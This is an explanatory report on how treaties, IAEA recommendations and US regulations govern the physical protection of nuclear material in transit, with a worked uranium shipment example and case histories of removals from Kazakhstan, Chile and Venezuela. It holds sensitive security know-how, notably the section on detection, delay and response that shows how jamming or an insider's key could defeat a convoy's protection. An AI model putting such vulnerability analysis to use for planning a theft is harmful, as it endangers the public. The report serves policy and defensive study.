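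The point where responsibility for protecting a shipment passes between states depends on the mode of transport. By land, it is the border. By air, it is normally where the material is loaded or unloaded, whatever the aircraft's nationality, though states can agree otherwise. There is no standard point at sea, so the states have to choose one. They should also agree on who protects a ship while it is in a transit state's waters.

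INFCIRC/225 goes beyond Article 4 by recommending that the shipping state not only inform transit states but also obtain their cooperation in protecting the material and responding to an attempted theft or sabotage. The guide adds that this notice should not restrict the right of ships and aircraft to pass. Neither the Convention nor the guide specifies how many days' notice to give, and the guide recommends only enough time for every state to complete its arrangements.

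### If the material goes missing

Article 5 applies when someone steals nuclear material or makes a credible threat to do so. A party must inform other states that appear affected, and the IAEA where appropriate, as soon as possible. Subject to their own law, parties must help "to the maximum feasible extent" when any state, even one outside the Convention, asks for help recovering the material. They exchange information to check the shipping container or find the material, and they ensure the material's return. The states concerned decide among themselves how to cooperate.

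Each party names a point of contact so that officials know whom to call. The original treaty also required parties to tell one another which central authority was responsible for protection and recovery, but the Amendment removed that requirement from Article 5.

States have to exchange details that would be useful to a thief, such as routes, times and response plans. Article 6 requires each party to protect information it receives in confidence from another party. Since the Amendment, the recipient also needs the other party's consent before passing the information on. A party that gives confidential information to a state outside the Convention must take steps to keep it confidential there.

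Article 6 also lets a party withhold information if its law forbids disclosure, or if disclosure would jeopardise its security or the protection of the material. A party can therefore lawfully refuse another government's request for proof of an assurance.

### A shipment of 6 kg of uranium-235

Suppose a company in State A, a party to the Convention, wants to send about 6.5 kg of uranium enriched to 93% to a research reactor in State C, which is not a party. The uranium contains about 6 kg of uranium-235, so the consignment is Category I. It will travel on a ship registered in State A that calls at a port in State B, another party.

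State A has to obtain the assurance before it authorises the export. State C is not a party, so it cannot take over this duty, as only parties can. State A therefore needs State C's government to promise Category I protection from the handover point to the reactor. It cannot use State C's membership as evidence, so it has to use one of the other three methods. A formal agreement is the natural choice, since INFCIRC/225 already recommends a written one for Category I.

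Article 3 requires State B to protect the uranium in its port, and State A can treat State B's membership as a sign that it is ready to do so. State A must still tell State B in advance that the ship will call, and should include State B in the written agreement. The agreement needs to cover who guards the ship in port and whether State A's guards may keep their weapons. State B doesn't have to obtain any assurances, because the shipment starts or ends in a state that is party to the convention. If the container spends a night ashore, State B must, as far as practicable, keep it in storage that meets the Category I level.

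The three governments could agree that State C takes over responsibility when the container reaches the quay in its port. Under that agreement, State A would be responsible for the sea voyage, since the ship is registered there and is carrying the uranium from its territory.

If thieves took the container from State B's port, State B would have to inform State A and any other state that appeared to be affected, and both parties would have to help recover it if asked. If the theft happened in State C, State C would have no duty under the Convention to tell anyone, although State A and State B would have to help if it asked. Once the uranium reached the reactor, the Convention's transport rules would no longer apply, and State C would owe State A only what it had promised separately.

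If State A is also outside the Convention, State B is the only party on the route and must refuse the shipment unless it has received assurances, as far as practicable. If State A is a party and State C later returns the uranium, State A must have an assurance before authorising the import.

### How the United States turned the treaty into rules

The American rules show what these duties mean for a company. The NRC published most of them on 26 March 1987, less than seven weeks after the Convention entered into force. Appendix E to Part 73, the NRC's physical protection regulations, reproduces Annex I almost word for word. The details below date from July 2026, except those on Category III exports, which come from an older copy of the rule.

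*§ 73.72 Requirement for advance notice of shipment*, in the US Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), covers shipments of Category I and II material and of used reactor fuel. The company must send written notice that reaches NRC headquarters at least 10 days before the shipment leaves. The notice names the shipper, receiver and carriers, describes the material, and lists the route, modes of transport and transfer points. It also gives the expected times of departure, entry into each country and final arrival. The government needs the same details to inform transit states under Article 4.

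The company then telephones the NRC's operations center at least two days before departure, again two hours before, and once the shipment arrives. It must also call if the schedule changes by more than six hours. If State A in the example were the United States and the uranium left at noon on 20 March, the written notice would be due by noon on 10 March, the first call by noon on 18 March and the second at 10 a.m. on 20 March. Under *§ 73.27 Notification requirements*, also in the eCFR, a company that hands Category I material to a carrier must immediately tell the receiver when the material left, who is carrying it and when it should arrive.

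The NRC's *§ 73.73 Requirement for advance notice and protection of export shipments* sets a lighter procedure for Category III exports. The company sends a written notice 10 days ahead but doesn't have to make the series of telephone calls. It must also assure Annex I protection for the shipment outside the United States. The eCFR's *§ 73.74 Requirement for advance notice and protection of import shipments* applies the same procedure to Category III imports from countries outside the Convention. For imports from those countries, the importer must assure Annex I protection abroad for every category and for used fuel.

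These rules make a company responsible for part of what Article 4 requires of the state. The company can choose a reliable carrier and require protection in the contract, but it has no authority over foreign police. A Category I shipment needs close communication with response forces, so the assurance would mean little without the foreign government's cooperation.

The US government does its own check when a company applies for an export licence. The eCFR's *§ 110.42 Export licensing criteria* makes adequate physical security one of several conditions for exporting material such as enriched uranium for peaceful use. The others include IAEA safeguards, no use in nuclear explosives, and American consent before the receiving country passes the material on or reprocesses it. An export equivalent to more than about 3 grams of plutonium also needs a cooperation agreement between the governments.

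Further conditions apply to highly enriched uranium for a research reactor. The NRC must find that the reactor cannot use any available fuel or target below 20% enrichment, and that the US government is actively developing one that it can use. The recipient must also promise to switch when that fuel or target becomes available. Different conditions apply to highly enriched uranium for making medical isotopes. For the shipment in the example, the research reactor conditions could be harder to satisfy than those on protection during the journey.

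The eCFR's *§ 110.44 Physical security standards* requires protection in the receiving country to be at least comparable to INFCIRC/225, Revision 5. The recipient's government must assure the United States of this in writing, and the NRC also uses information from country visits, exchanges and other sources. The requirement continues after delivery, so in the example it would also cover the uranium at State C's reactor.

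The NRC makes this judgement for a whole country and keeps it under review. This avoids repeating the same inquiry for every licence, but it can hide large differences between sites, since a country with a well-run regulator may still have a poorly secured warehouse at one of its ports. The rule also refers to a particular edition of INFCIRC/225, and the NRC didn't adopt Revision 5 until July 2014, more than three years after its publication. The next edition will probably need another change to the rule before it applies to American exports.

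The NRC is revising some of these rules. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the June proposal that also covers HALEU, would replace many detailed instructions with performance goals. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American think tank that supports advanced reactors, gives 12 January 2027 as the expected date for the final version. It also lists a final rule revising export requirements for 27 August 2026, so the licensing conditions described here may have changed.

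### Promises that nobody checks

"As far as practicable" is a reasonable qualification for emergencies, such as when a ship with engine trouble may have to enter a small port with no secure storage. But the Convention sets no test of what is practicable, so the state responsible for protection is the first to judge whether it did enough. A government could use the same words to excuse a port it had neglected to equip.

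A more serious weakness is that no international body receives or examines the assurances. A shipping state can accept a one-page letter, and the Convention doesn't require it to show the letter to anyone. Parties must send their laws and regulations on physical protection to the IAEA's Director General, who circulates them to the other parties. Those documents show what a government requires of its carriers, but not whether a particular lorry had an escort.

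If one party believes that another has broken its promise, they must first consult. Either can then take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of those procedures when it joined. These procedures are of little use during a shipment. A supplier's most practical remedy is to refuse the next licence, which may be an effective threat against a country that depends on imported fuel. A transit state has much less protection, because it may have no trade to withhold from the exporting or importing country.

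No international inspectorate checks transports, so each state has to do it. The amended treaty calls for these checks as part of each state's licensing system, but only so far as is reasonable and practicable. A regulator with experienced inspectors may do this well, but if the regulator is weak, the shipping state may have no independent evidence unless it has negotiated a right to visit.

The IAEA's advisory missions could supply some of that evidence. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, reports that only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities requested a physical protection mission in the past five years. Revision 5 doesn't mention the missions, and NTI wants the next edition to recommend them explicitly. More missions would help a shipping state judge another country's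 general standards, but a review every few years could still miss a badly protected shipment.

### The case for leaving protection to each state

Governments have good reasons to accept this arrangement. Physical protection can require armed force, which a state's police and soldiers have the legal authority to use on its territory. If an international body approved the plan for a shipment, a government could blame that body when the plan failed.

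Inspecting a shipment beforehand also makes it harder to keep secret, because the inspector needs to know its route, timing and escort, and every extra person with that information could leak it. IAEA safeguards inspectors also see sensitive information, but a state's uranium accounts are much less useful to an armed gang than a lorry's departure time.

States also have a stronger motive to comply with physical protection rules than with safeguards, because a government is normally among the victims of a theft and wants to prevent it. But a bomb made from stolen uranium might explode in another country, so a government that thinks it is an unlikely target could spend too little on guards, even if it had no wish to help a thief.

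States have the strongest sovereignty objection to foreign control of guards and to inspections that reveal the plans for a current shipment, and a weaker one to checks after delivery. A shipping state could ask for records of the handover times, the seals and any alarms without learning the next route, and an international body could review a sample in confidence. Repeated shipments would need more care, since old records can reveal a pattern. Governments already accept visits by a supplier's officials under some agreements, so they could negotiate a right to see these records in the same way.

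## What shippers, carriers and guards must do under INFCIRC/225

INFCIRC/225 is much more demanding than Annex I of the Convention, which does not require an escort or a radio in the cab for a lorry carrying 1.9 kg of plutonium. Chapter 6 of Revision 5, the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), covers what shippers, carriers, guards and receivers should do for each category of material. Its recommendations bind a company only through national rules or a supply agreement. The IAEA's 2015 transport guide explains the chapter and adds detailed advice.

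The chapter sets basic measures for Category III. Category II keeps all of them and adds more, and Category I adds the strictest. Material below Category III needs only the care that a good haulage firm gives any cargo, with protection against theft in proportion to its price.

### Rules for every journey

Some rules apply to all three categories, though more rigorously to the higher ones. Nuclear material is more exposed on the road than in a guarded building, so the journey should be as short as possible. The carrier should keep transfers between vehicles few and quick, since the load is stationary then and more people have access to it. The route should avoid areas affected by natural disasters, civil disorder or a known threat. Nobody should leave the load unattended for longer than necessary, and storage on the way should be as secure as the category requires.

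Other rules are meant to keep thieves from learning enough to plan an attack. The carrier should vary its times and routes, and as few people as possible should know the schedule in advance. The authorities should confirm beforehand that the people involved are trustworthy.

These rules can conflict. A carrier that varies its route must sometimes take a longer one, and a shipper that uses scheduled trains or flights has little control over the timing. Revision 5 therefore applies the rules only as far as is "operationally practicable". Under the IAEA guide, for example, a driver with a small nuclear package among other cargo may leave the van briefly to make another delivery.

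The guide does not forbid splitting a large load into several shipments in a lower category. A shipper who prefers several Category III shipments to one Category II shipment should consider the current threat, how much material would be in transit at once, and whether the authorities could respond to simultaneous attacks. Splitting a load for convenience should not weaken security. The guide sets no limit on the total amount of material, so a regulator has to decide each case.

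### What each category adds

| Category | Before departure | Protecting the load | Guards, communication and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Notice to the receiver; agreement on the handover; search of the vehicle | Closed, locked vehicle or container; locks and seals where practicable | Enough guards or response forces for the category; a means of calling for help |
| II adds | Transport security plan; receiver's confirmation that it is ready; written security instructions; second search just before loading | Continuous surveillance; barriers to delay thieves; no sharing of a road or rail vehicle with other shippers' cargo | Continual two-way voice communication; arrangements for response forces along the route; armed guards where the threat justifies them and the law allows |
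| I adds | Detailed examination of the plan; a second authorisation before departure | Vehicle or ship designed to resist attack | Guards with every shipment; transport control centre; redundant, diverse and secure communications; frequent reports |

The notice to the receiver gives the mode of transport, the expected arrival time and the exact handover point if this is before the final destination. It must arrive early enough for the receiver to arrange its own protection. For Category III, the handover agreement can be an ordinary commercial one. The IAEA guide adds that a carrier should pass the package only to other carriers it knows to be genuine. If the carrier is based in another country, the shipper's regulator should confirm it is suitable.

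Locked or sealed packages weighing more than 2 tonnes may travel on an open vehicle, presumably because thieves would need a crane to remove them. In Category I, such a package also needs extra protection, such as more guards, and must have several locks that open only with two different keys, held by two people. A broken seal reveals possible tampering only when somebody checks it, which could be hours after a theft, so the guide warns against treating seals as a substitute for alarms or surveillance.

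For the lorry with 1.9 kg of plutonium, which is in Category II, Revision 5 calls for much of what Annex I omits. Someone must watch the load continuously, though partly by camera if necessary, and the crew must be able to talk to the designated response forces throughout the journey. The plutonium can't share the lorry with another company's goods. Revision 5 still doesn't call for an escort, but an appendix to the guide would have guards accompany Category II shipments as well as Category I.

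A transport control centre tracks a Category I shipment's position and security status, stays in contact with the crew, and calls the response forces if there is an attack. Its communications must be redundant, so that a single failure does not cut off contact with the convoy. They must also use different equipment and frequencies, because thieves could block two identical radios by jamming one frequency, and they must be secure against eavesdropping, for example through encryption. The centre needs controlled access, vetted staff, an alarm system and emergency power, since attackers might try to disable it first.

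### Detection, delay and response

A locked door only keeps a thief out until the thief has cut through it. It is useful if somebody notices the attack and response forces arrive before the cutting is finished. Physical protection therefore depends on detection, delay and response working together. Detection includes assessment, in which the control centre decides whether an alarm is real. The basic condition is:

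delay remaining after the alarm > time to assess the alarm + time for response forces to arrive

Delaying thieves helps the defenders only after the alarm. If thieves spend ten minutes cutting through a wall before anyone notices, those ten minutes give the defenders no extra time to respond.

The times in this example are invented. Thieves stop a lorry on a country road. They need 9 minutes to cut into the cargo compartment, 5 to release the container inside and 3 to load it onto their own vehicle, a total of 17 minutes. An alarm sounds as soon as they start cutting. The control centre takes 1 minute to confirm the attack, and the police arrive 13 minutes later.

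| Situation | Time thieves still need after the alarm reaches the control centre | Time until response forces arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 17 minutes | 14 minutes | Police arrive with 3 minutes to spare |
| Jamming delays the alarm by 4 minutes | 13 minutes | 14 minutes | Police arrive 1 minute too late |
| An accomplice supplies the key to the compartment | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | Police arrive 6 minutes too late |
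| The same accomplice, but a response team follows 4 minutes behind the lorry | 8 minutes | 5 minutes | Team arrives with 3 minutes to spare |

The stolen key weakens protection more than the jamming does because it removes the strongest barrier. A closer response team would help, but a thicker wall would not. The IAEA guide recommends that response forces follow the shipment at a reasonable distance if local forces could not arrive in time.

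The calculation also assumes that the lorry stays where it is. If thieves can drive it away, they can open it wherever they choose. For Category I, the guide therefore recommends a device that one person in the cab can use to disable the lorry within seconds. Skilled mechanics should need longer to restart the lorry than response forces need to arrive, and threatening the driver should not help thieves restart it. The crew should use the device only when someone appears to be trying to take control of the shipment, and without endangering themselves or the public.

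Visible guards and armour may deter thieves from trying. The guide lists deterrence as one of the functions of physical protection, but it is hard to measure. Analysts generally assess whether a system could defeat an attack.

### A Category I consignment by road and sea

In the earlier example, a company in State A is sending 6.5 kg of uranium, enriched to 93%, to a research reactor in State C. A lorry takes the uranium to a port in State A, a ship carries it to State C, and a second lorry delivers it to the reactor. The account below describes what happens if everyone follows both Revision 5 and the IAEA's 2015 guide.

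The shipper, or the carrier if the state prefers, first writes a transport security plan. The plan describes the uranium, its package and the vehicles. It lists the main route, the alternatives and the conditions for switching between them, all planned stops, and the people authorised to take delivery. It must also state who is in command at each stage and what the crew should do after a breakdown or an attack. The plan must match the written agreement between the governments.

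State A's regulator then examines whether the barriers would give guards or response forces enough time to stop a theft. It can order an exercise to test part of the plan, or return the plan for changes. In the earlier version of this example, the ship called at a port in State B. The guide advises against ports of call for Category I shipments, so the regulator would probably ask why the ship could not sail directly.

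Even after approving the plan, the regulator reviews each Category I shipment before departure, because one plan may cover a series of similar shipments and conditions can change after approval. It checks the latest intelligence and conditions along the route, sometimes by sending people to look at it, and can then authorise the shipment, attach conditions or refuse. The reactor must also confirm that it is ready to receive the uranium.

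Trained staff search the lorry immediately before loading. Guards watch the loading, and the carrier checks the locks, seals and alarms before departure. Security staff also inspect the crew's belongings and anything else that goes on board.

On the road, a guard or a crew member with security duties sits beside the driver, and at least one other vehicle carries more guards. The guards look out for signs of an attack, and an unmarked car may drive some distance ahead. The lorry should preferably be built to resist attack. If the convoy must stop overnight, it uses a secure site arranged in advance, where guards watch the immobilised lorry or lock it in a guarded building. The plan also identifies "safe havens" for emergencies.

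At the port, before loading begins, security staff search the nearby quayside and the whole ship, including the engine room, the stores and the hull below the waterline. The carrier checks the locks and seals again as the container moves from lorry to ship. The ship is dedicated to the shipment and may carry no cargo other than nuclear material. Its crew keep the bridge, engine room and communications area locked during the voyage. Guards travel on the ship, on an accompanying vessel or on both. They should have a protected control room, preferably near the ship's centre line, where an attack from outside is less likely to disable it. The guide also suggests equipment to warn the guards of approaching ships and aircraft.

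State C takes over responsibility when the container reaches the agreed quay there, and the person named in the plan reports the handover to the control centre. The same rules apply to the second lorry as to the first. At the reactor, staff check the packages, seals and contents and immediately notify the shipper that the uranium has arrived. If it does not arrive within the agreed interval, they must alert the shipper, the carrier and the regulator. After delivery, the shipper or carrier reviews the journey and sends the findings to the regulator.

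Different rules would apply if part of the journey were by rail or air. A Category I train should run without interruption as far as practicable, with guards close to the wagon and able to talk to the driver. A Category I flight needs a cargo aircraft carrying only nuclear material. Category II material may share a cargo aircraft with other goods if it is in a locked and sealed compartment or container. The guide advises avoiding rivers and canals for both categories where possible.

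### Armed guards

Revision 5 encourages states to use armed guards for every Category I shipment, and for Category II when the threat justifies it, but only as far as their laws allow. The recommendations cannot give private guards the right to carry guns, which some states reserve for the police and armed forces. A guard who is lawfully armed in State A may be committing a crime by carrying the gun ashore in State C.

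When the guards are unarmed, the carrier has to compensate, which for Category II material could mean closer monitoring and more barriers. For Category I, Revision 5 suggests adding barriers inside and outside the cargo area and using non-lethal agents to incapacitate attackers. The IAEA guide treats guards and barriers as partly interchangeable, because a small or unarmed guard force is easier to overcome and depends more on a vehicle that can resist attack until help comes.

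The substitution has limits. In the hypothetical example, unarmed guards would be enough near a town where police could arrive in 14 minutes, but not on a mountain road an hour from the nearest station. Extra locks are unlikely to add 45 minutes of delay, so the carrier would have to choose another route or arrange for an armed response team to follow the convoy. Guards strong enough to defeat the expected attackers can make separate response forces unnecessary.

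### Advance notice and secrecy

The receiver, regulators, transit states and response forces all need information about a shipment that would also help a thief. The journey also takes place in public. The World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, treats good communication as essential to public trust in its guide to good practice, but insists on protecting sensitive details of the movement (WNTI, 2014).

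The basic rule in Revision 5 is to tell people only what their job requires. The IAEA guide suggests dividing the security plan into parts, so that port staff could know when to expect the ship but not how many guards are on board. People should pass a trustworthiness check before receiving advance information about a shipment. Staff should use codes or secure channels for messages about security. The shipment's location should be readily available to the shipper or carrier, and to the receiver when appropriate, but not to everyone who handles the paperwork.

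Firefighters can see that a vehicle's cargo is radioactive from the warning signs used under transport safety rules, but thieves can use the same signs to identify which lorry to follow. Revision 5 calls for great restraint in using special markings. The guide allows a carrier to leave off the usual signs if the safety regulator accepts another way to inform the emergency services. For example, emergency staff could travel with the convoy, or the control centre could tell the fire service about the cargo after an accident.

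Fixed appointments also make a shipment more predictable. The guide advises carriers to vary their schedules but says keeping to the schedule is particularly important when there is a formal handover agreement. A carrier can follow both pieces of advice by choosing an unexpected date and route before notifying anyone, then keeping to them unless conditions change.

Revision 5 sets no numerical limit on how many people may know the transport plan, and each state decides what information is sensitive. This discretion is reasonable for a domestic journey, but the secrecy of the plan for an international one can depend on the least careful government that receives it.

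### What the IAEA's transport guides add

Revision 5 lets each state choose how to regulate. The IAEA's 2015 guide describes two main approaches. In the prescriptive approach, the regulator lists the locks, radios, guards and other measures that a shipment needs, and the company provides them. In the performance-based approach, the company must show that its system would defeat the attackers described in the state's design basis threat or threat assessment. A state can combine the two, for example by using the performance-based approach for Category I and the prescriptive approach for lower categories.

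A fixed list of security measures makes inspection easier but can miss a weakness specific to one route. Under the performance-based approach, a team of specialists looks for weaknesses in the proposed journey, including transfers, stops and stretches of road that response forces can't reach quickly. The team gathers data on how well the equipment and people perform and uses models to estimate how an attack would go. It can check those models with discussion exercises or mock attacks.

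The 2015 guide also separates the risk of theft from the risk of sabotage. An attacker who blows up a cask on the road doesn't need to carry anything away, so the theft category may understate the danger. A regulator should consider both risks and apply the stricter requirements. WNTI's guide similarly covers Category I and II shipments and any other nuclear shipment whose sabotage could cause serious radiological harm.

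The IAEA's 2024 transport guide is more technical and covers other radioactive material as well as nuclear material. It divides the design of a security system into three phases: identifying what the system must do, designing it, and assessing whether it works. It has separate guidance on vehicles, escorts, control centres, communications, staff training, and managing how safety and security affect each other. The guide supplements Revision 5 and the 2015 guide without replacing either.

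### Revision 6

Revision 6 of INFCIRC/225 is still being drafted, if the work is on schedule. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), the project plan for the revision, gives a provisional schedule from December 2024, with drafting from January 2025 to February 2027. Member states would then comment between July and October 2027, and the IAEA would publish the revision in the second quarter of 2029, when Revision 5 would be 18 years old.

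The agency began reviewing the text in 2019, in meetings that involved more than 100 people from over 60 states. The participants concluded that Revision 5 was still largely relevant but needed clearer definitions and some updates. Since January 2011, the agency had published 29 new guidance documents on nuclear security and revised seven others. The terms in Revision 5 did not always match those in related documents. The IAEA plan lists other subjects that may need more text, including insiders, computer security, emerging threats and maintaining protection during a pandemic or natural disaster. Drafters must first consider whether a more detailed guide could cover the subject instead.

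Lackner notes more specifically that chapter 6 never mentions insiders, although a member of staff could pass details of a shipment to thieves. Lackner proposes adding to the list of common rules an item on "minimizing the opportunity for an insider to divert nuclear material" or to give outsiders sensitive information about the vehicle.

Chapter 6 includes some protections against insiders, such as trustworthiness checks and limits on who knows the schedule. These measures help keep untrustworthy people out, but they do less to stop someone who passes the checks and later takes a bribe or is threatened by thieves. The two-key rule for heavy packages on open vehicles addresses that danger, but it covers only a few shipments. The 2015 guide goes further by suggesting at least two people in each vehicle of a Category I road convoy, so that each could notice and respond to wrongdoing by the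 other.

NTI wants states to set up formal programmes against insider threats, at national level, at individual sites or both. It argues that insiders took part in nearly every nuclear theft or act of sabotage whose details are known. Its best-known example is the 2014 sabotage of the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in Belgium by an insider whom investigators never identified. A case at a power plant offers little direct evidence about lorries and ships, but a carrier's dispatcher also has authorised access and knowledge that an outsider lacks.

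On drones, NTI cites attempted attacks on nuclear facilities, including incidents in Ukraine, France and the Middle East. Revision 5 already recommends that states consider attacks from the air and from a distance. Lackner would broaden this passage to cover attacks using any new technology that a state's threat assessment identifies. NTI agrees and wants the design basis threat to include tactics that attackers have used in the country or nearby. It also wants the IAEA's more detailed guides to set a minimum threat for Category I material that includes drones, cyberattacks, a well-placed insider and a modest group of armed outsiders working in more than one team.

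The criticism on computer security is easier to confirm from the text. According to Lackner, Revision 5 mentions cyberattacks in only two paragraphs, both in the chapters on facilities. A thief who hacked a carrier's tracking system could learn where a convoy was without following it. Lackner and NTI would add computer security throughout the document, including the transport rules, because a separate chapter might make it look optional. The 2015 guide already tells states to protect the computers that track shipments and hold sensitive information, so a state that follows it has less to gain from the change.

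There are practical reasons to keep INFCIRC/225 general. All member states have to agree on the wording, and Lackner expects that the new edition will have to last at least ten years, during which nobody can predict which technologies will matter most. Lackner also warns that more ambitious changes would take longer to have any effect, because some supply agreements name a particular revision. According to the IAEA plan, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinates nuclear export controls, also use INFCIRC/225 as their standard of effective protection for certain exports. Frequent changes would make that standard harder to apply.

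NTI accepts much of this argument and would also leave technical methods to the guides. But it warns that if the main text is too vague, states may treat it as an aspiration, and reviewers will have nothing definite to compare a country's practice with. NTI drew on Lackner's paper, and their proposals differ mainly over how much the main text should specify.

The argument for general wording is convincing for drones, because their capabilities are changing quickly and each state can include them in its own threat assessment. It is much weaker for insiders, because a sentence about them in chapter 6 would not go out of date.

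## Two removals of uranium, and the record of thefts in transit

Governments rarely describe how they moved highly enriched uranium, even years later. Two removals to the United States are exceptions, because officials declassified a frank report on one and took journalists along on the other.

### Project Sapphire, 1994

The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan had made fuel for a secret Soviet submarine project, and the leftover uranium was still there when the Soviet Union collapsed. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes how the plant's director approached an American diplomat about the uranium in September 1993. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995), the plant relied on locks, gates and militiamen with dogs, and American officials had information suggesting that Iran knew about the site. They considered paying for better security, but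 Kazakhstan could not afford the upkeep, and they would never have been sure how secure the uranium was.

The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, since declassified, describes about 2,200 kg of mixed material, from lumps of metal to contaminated graphite. The material contained roughly 600 kg of uranium-235, at about 90% enrichment. Other accounts give 600 kg as the weight of all the uranium, which would mean about 540 kg of uranium-235. Either figure is more than 100 times the Category I threshold.

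A team of 31 Americans arrived in October 1994 and spent four weeks moving the contents of 1,032 containers into 448 shipping drums. The drums could survive an air crash, but they also made the uranium safe for anyone, including a thief, to handle.

Kazakh militiamen, police and army special forces guarded the lorries on the 18-mile drive to the airport, along closed and brightly lit roads. At the airport, US Air Force security police joined the Kazakh soldiers around the aircraft. American military planes flew the uranium to Delaware, and unmarked Department of Energy lorries took it by varying routes to the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kassenova cites a description of these lorries as full of devices to immobilise, stun or kill hijackers. The after-action report records no formal handover, but in practice responsibility probably passed to the United States when the drums were on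 board the aircraft.

To keep the operation secret, the two governments negotiated through embassy staff instead of sending delegations, and a bus took the team to the plant before daylight and back after dark. But three huge C-5 transport planes were hard to hide at a provincial airport. Some of the civilian technicians phoned home over the local network and discussed classified details in their hotel, where foreigners could hear them.

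The team's communications were poor. The plan called for four secure contact points, but only two operated, one at Y-12 and one in a Pentagon logistics office. For the first week, the Pentagon's night staff had not heard of the project and could not get the keys for the encrypted phone. The office later went back to normal working hours. The team had no secure line to the US embassy in Kazakhstan.

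The departure went worse. The team was ready on 16 November, but bad weather, mechanical faults and outdated forecasts kept the aircraft away until the 19th, even though the US defence attaché was supplying current forecasts. The Pentagon had asked for five planes, but only three were waiting in Turkey, and the duty officers could not account for the other two. When a single plane reached Kazakhstan, officials sent half the uranium to meet it and kept the rest at Ulba until another arrived. They had planned a single convoy to surprise any attackers, but now they needed a second one on the same road. Some lorries also slid on black ice.

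The last aircraft left on 21 November, and three US cabinet secretaries announced the operation two days later, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research group that collects declassified documents. *International Safeguarding Sapphire Materials* (1996) adds that the United States then offered to place the uranium under IAEA safeguards, to show that its processing was irreversible.

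International law required very little of either government. Kazakhstan was not then a party to the Convention, so it had no treaty duty to guard the convoys. The United States was a party and would normally have needed an assurance before importing the uranium, but the Convention excludes military material. Lawyers could have argued either way about whether that exclusion applied, because the uranium came from a military programme that no longer existed, in a country that had renounced nuclear weapons. The 1993 revision of INFCIRC/225 was only advisory.

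Even if the Convention had applied, the countries along the route would have had no right to advance notice, because the planes refuelled in the air and did not land on the way. The United States consulted Russia anyway, since it needed Russian airspace and Russia might have claimed the uranium. In his letter to the Russian prime minister, Vice President Al Gore described the transfer in general terms and carefully avoided asking permission. American officials worried that somebody in Moscow might sell the information.

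### Chile, 2010

The uranium in Chile was fuel for two research reactors, RECH-1 in Santiago and RECH-2 at Lo Aguirre, a military site outside the city. *Cable 208394, Esfuerzos de la iniciativa para reducir la amenaza global* (2011), a leaked US embassy cable published by the Chilean investigative news site CIPER, gives the weights and enrichments, from which the last column is calculated.

| Fuel | Uranium | Enrichment | Uranium-235 |
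|---|---|---|---|
| Used fuel from RECH-1, supplied by Britain | 13.6 kg | 45% | 6.1 kg |
| Lightly irradiated fuel from RECH-2, supplied by France | 4.3 kg | 90% | 3.9 kg |
| Fresh fuel for RECH-2, supplied by France | 0.275 kg | 90% | 0.2 kg |
| Total | 18.2 kg | | 10.2 kg |

The total is an upper limit if the enrichments are those of the fresh fuel, because a reactor uses up some of the uranium-235. Without an allowance for radiation, 10.2 kg is Category I. Chile could have put the RECH-1 fuel in Category II if it was still radioactive enough. The RECH-2 fuel had about 4.1 kg of uranium-235, so by itself it was no higher than Category II.

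The May 2009 cable records that NNSA offered to supply the transport casks and pay for the journey, and that both sides agreed to finish by 30 April 2010. It was marked sensitive but unclassified, although it named the sites, quantities and deadline more than nine months before the shipment.

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck on 27 February 2010, about twelve hours after engineers finished fitting the protective casing. According to Time, whose reporter was with the team, NNSA officials spent four hours in a hotel lobby trying to contact the two sites. They could not reach one by phone, so the head of Chile's nuclear agency drove there to check that the uranium was safe. A tsunami had destroyed the port of San Antonio, from which the team had planned to sail. Arranging a new route through Valparaíso, 80 km to the north, took four days of meetings. An armed convoy left Lo Aguirre on the evening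 of 2 March, during a power cut and moments after a strong aftershock.

Two ships were waiting because NNSA had divided the load so that neither would carry enough for a bomb. The whole load was about two-fifths of the 25 kg of uranium-235 that safeguards inspectors count as a significant quantity, though Time calls it a bomb's worth. A bomb made from that little uranium would need a much more sophisticated design than the one dropped on Hiroshima. Dividing the load still limited what one successful attack could capture, but it left two ships to protect.

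The port was the weakest part of the journey. About a dozen dockworkers moved freely among the containers, and someone stole two of the three bottles of champagne that the team had brought to celebrate. The uranium was in heavy casks and much harder to steal, but the dockworkers could have tampered with a container or told an accomplice when it would be loaded. Then a crane malfunctioned, and the last container for the first ship swung above the deck until the operators regained control.

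The uranium still belonged to Chile at that moment. Under NNSA's contracts, title passes when the container rests on the ship and the crane's cables go slack. Chile still helped protect the uranium after title had passed, sending a gunboat to escort the first ship out of the harbour.

The voyage took two and a half weeks and went through the Panama Canal. CBS News' *Chile Gives U.S. Weapons-Grade Uranium* reports that the US Coast Guard escorted the shipment into Charleston, South Carolina. The fresh fuel then went to Y-12 and the used fuel to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *All HEU removed from Chile* (2010).

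The Convention applied much more clearly to the removal from Chile than to the one from Kazakhstan. Chile and the United States were both parties, so one of them needed an assurance before the uranium left the reactors. The Panama Canal probably counts as an internal waterway, which would have entitled Panama to advance notice. RECH-2 was originally built for Chilean defence programmes, which might have raised the question of military material again, but the reactor was in extended shutdown and the civilian nuclear commission was responsible for it.

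### What governments disclosed in 2026

In late April 2026 a convoy took the last highly enriched uranium out of a research reactor near Caracas, Venezuela, that had closed in 1991. NNSA (2026) gives the amount as 13.5 kg and the distance to the port as 100 miles. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) adds that it was used fuel enriched to just above 20%. It therefore contained about 2.7 kg of uranium-235, which puts it in Category II before any lowering of the category for radiation. The same amount of uranium-235 would have been in Category III if the fuel had been enriched to just below 20%.

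World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela* reports that the Venezuelan military protected the convoy. A specialised British ship then carried the fuel from Puerto Cabello to the United States. Because the carrier was British, the British nuclear regulator had to assess and approve the security plan (ONR, 2026), and its oversight filled the gap that the Convention leaves at sea.

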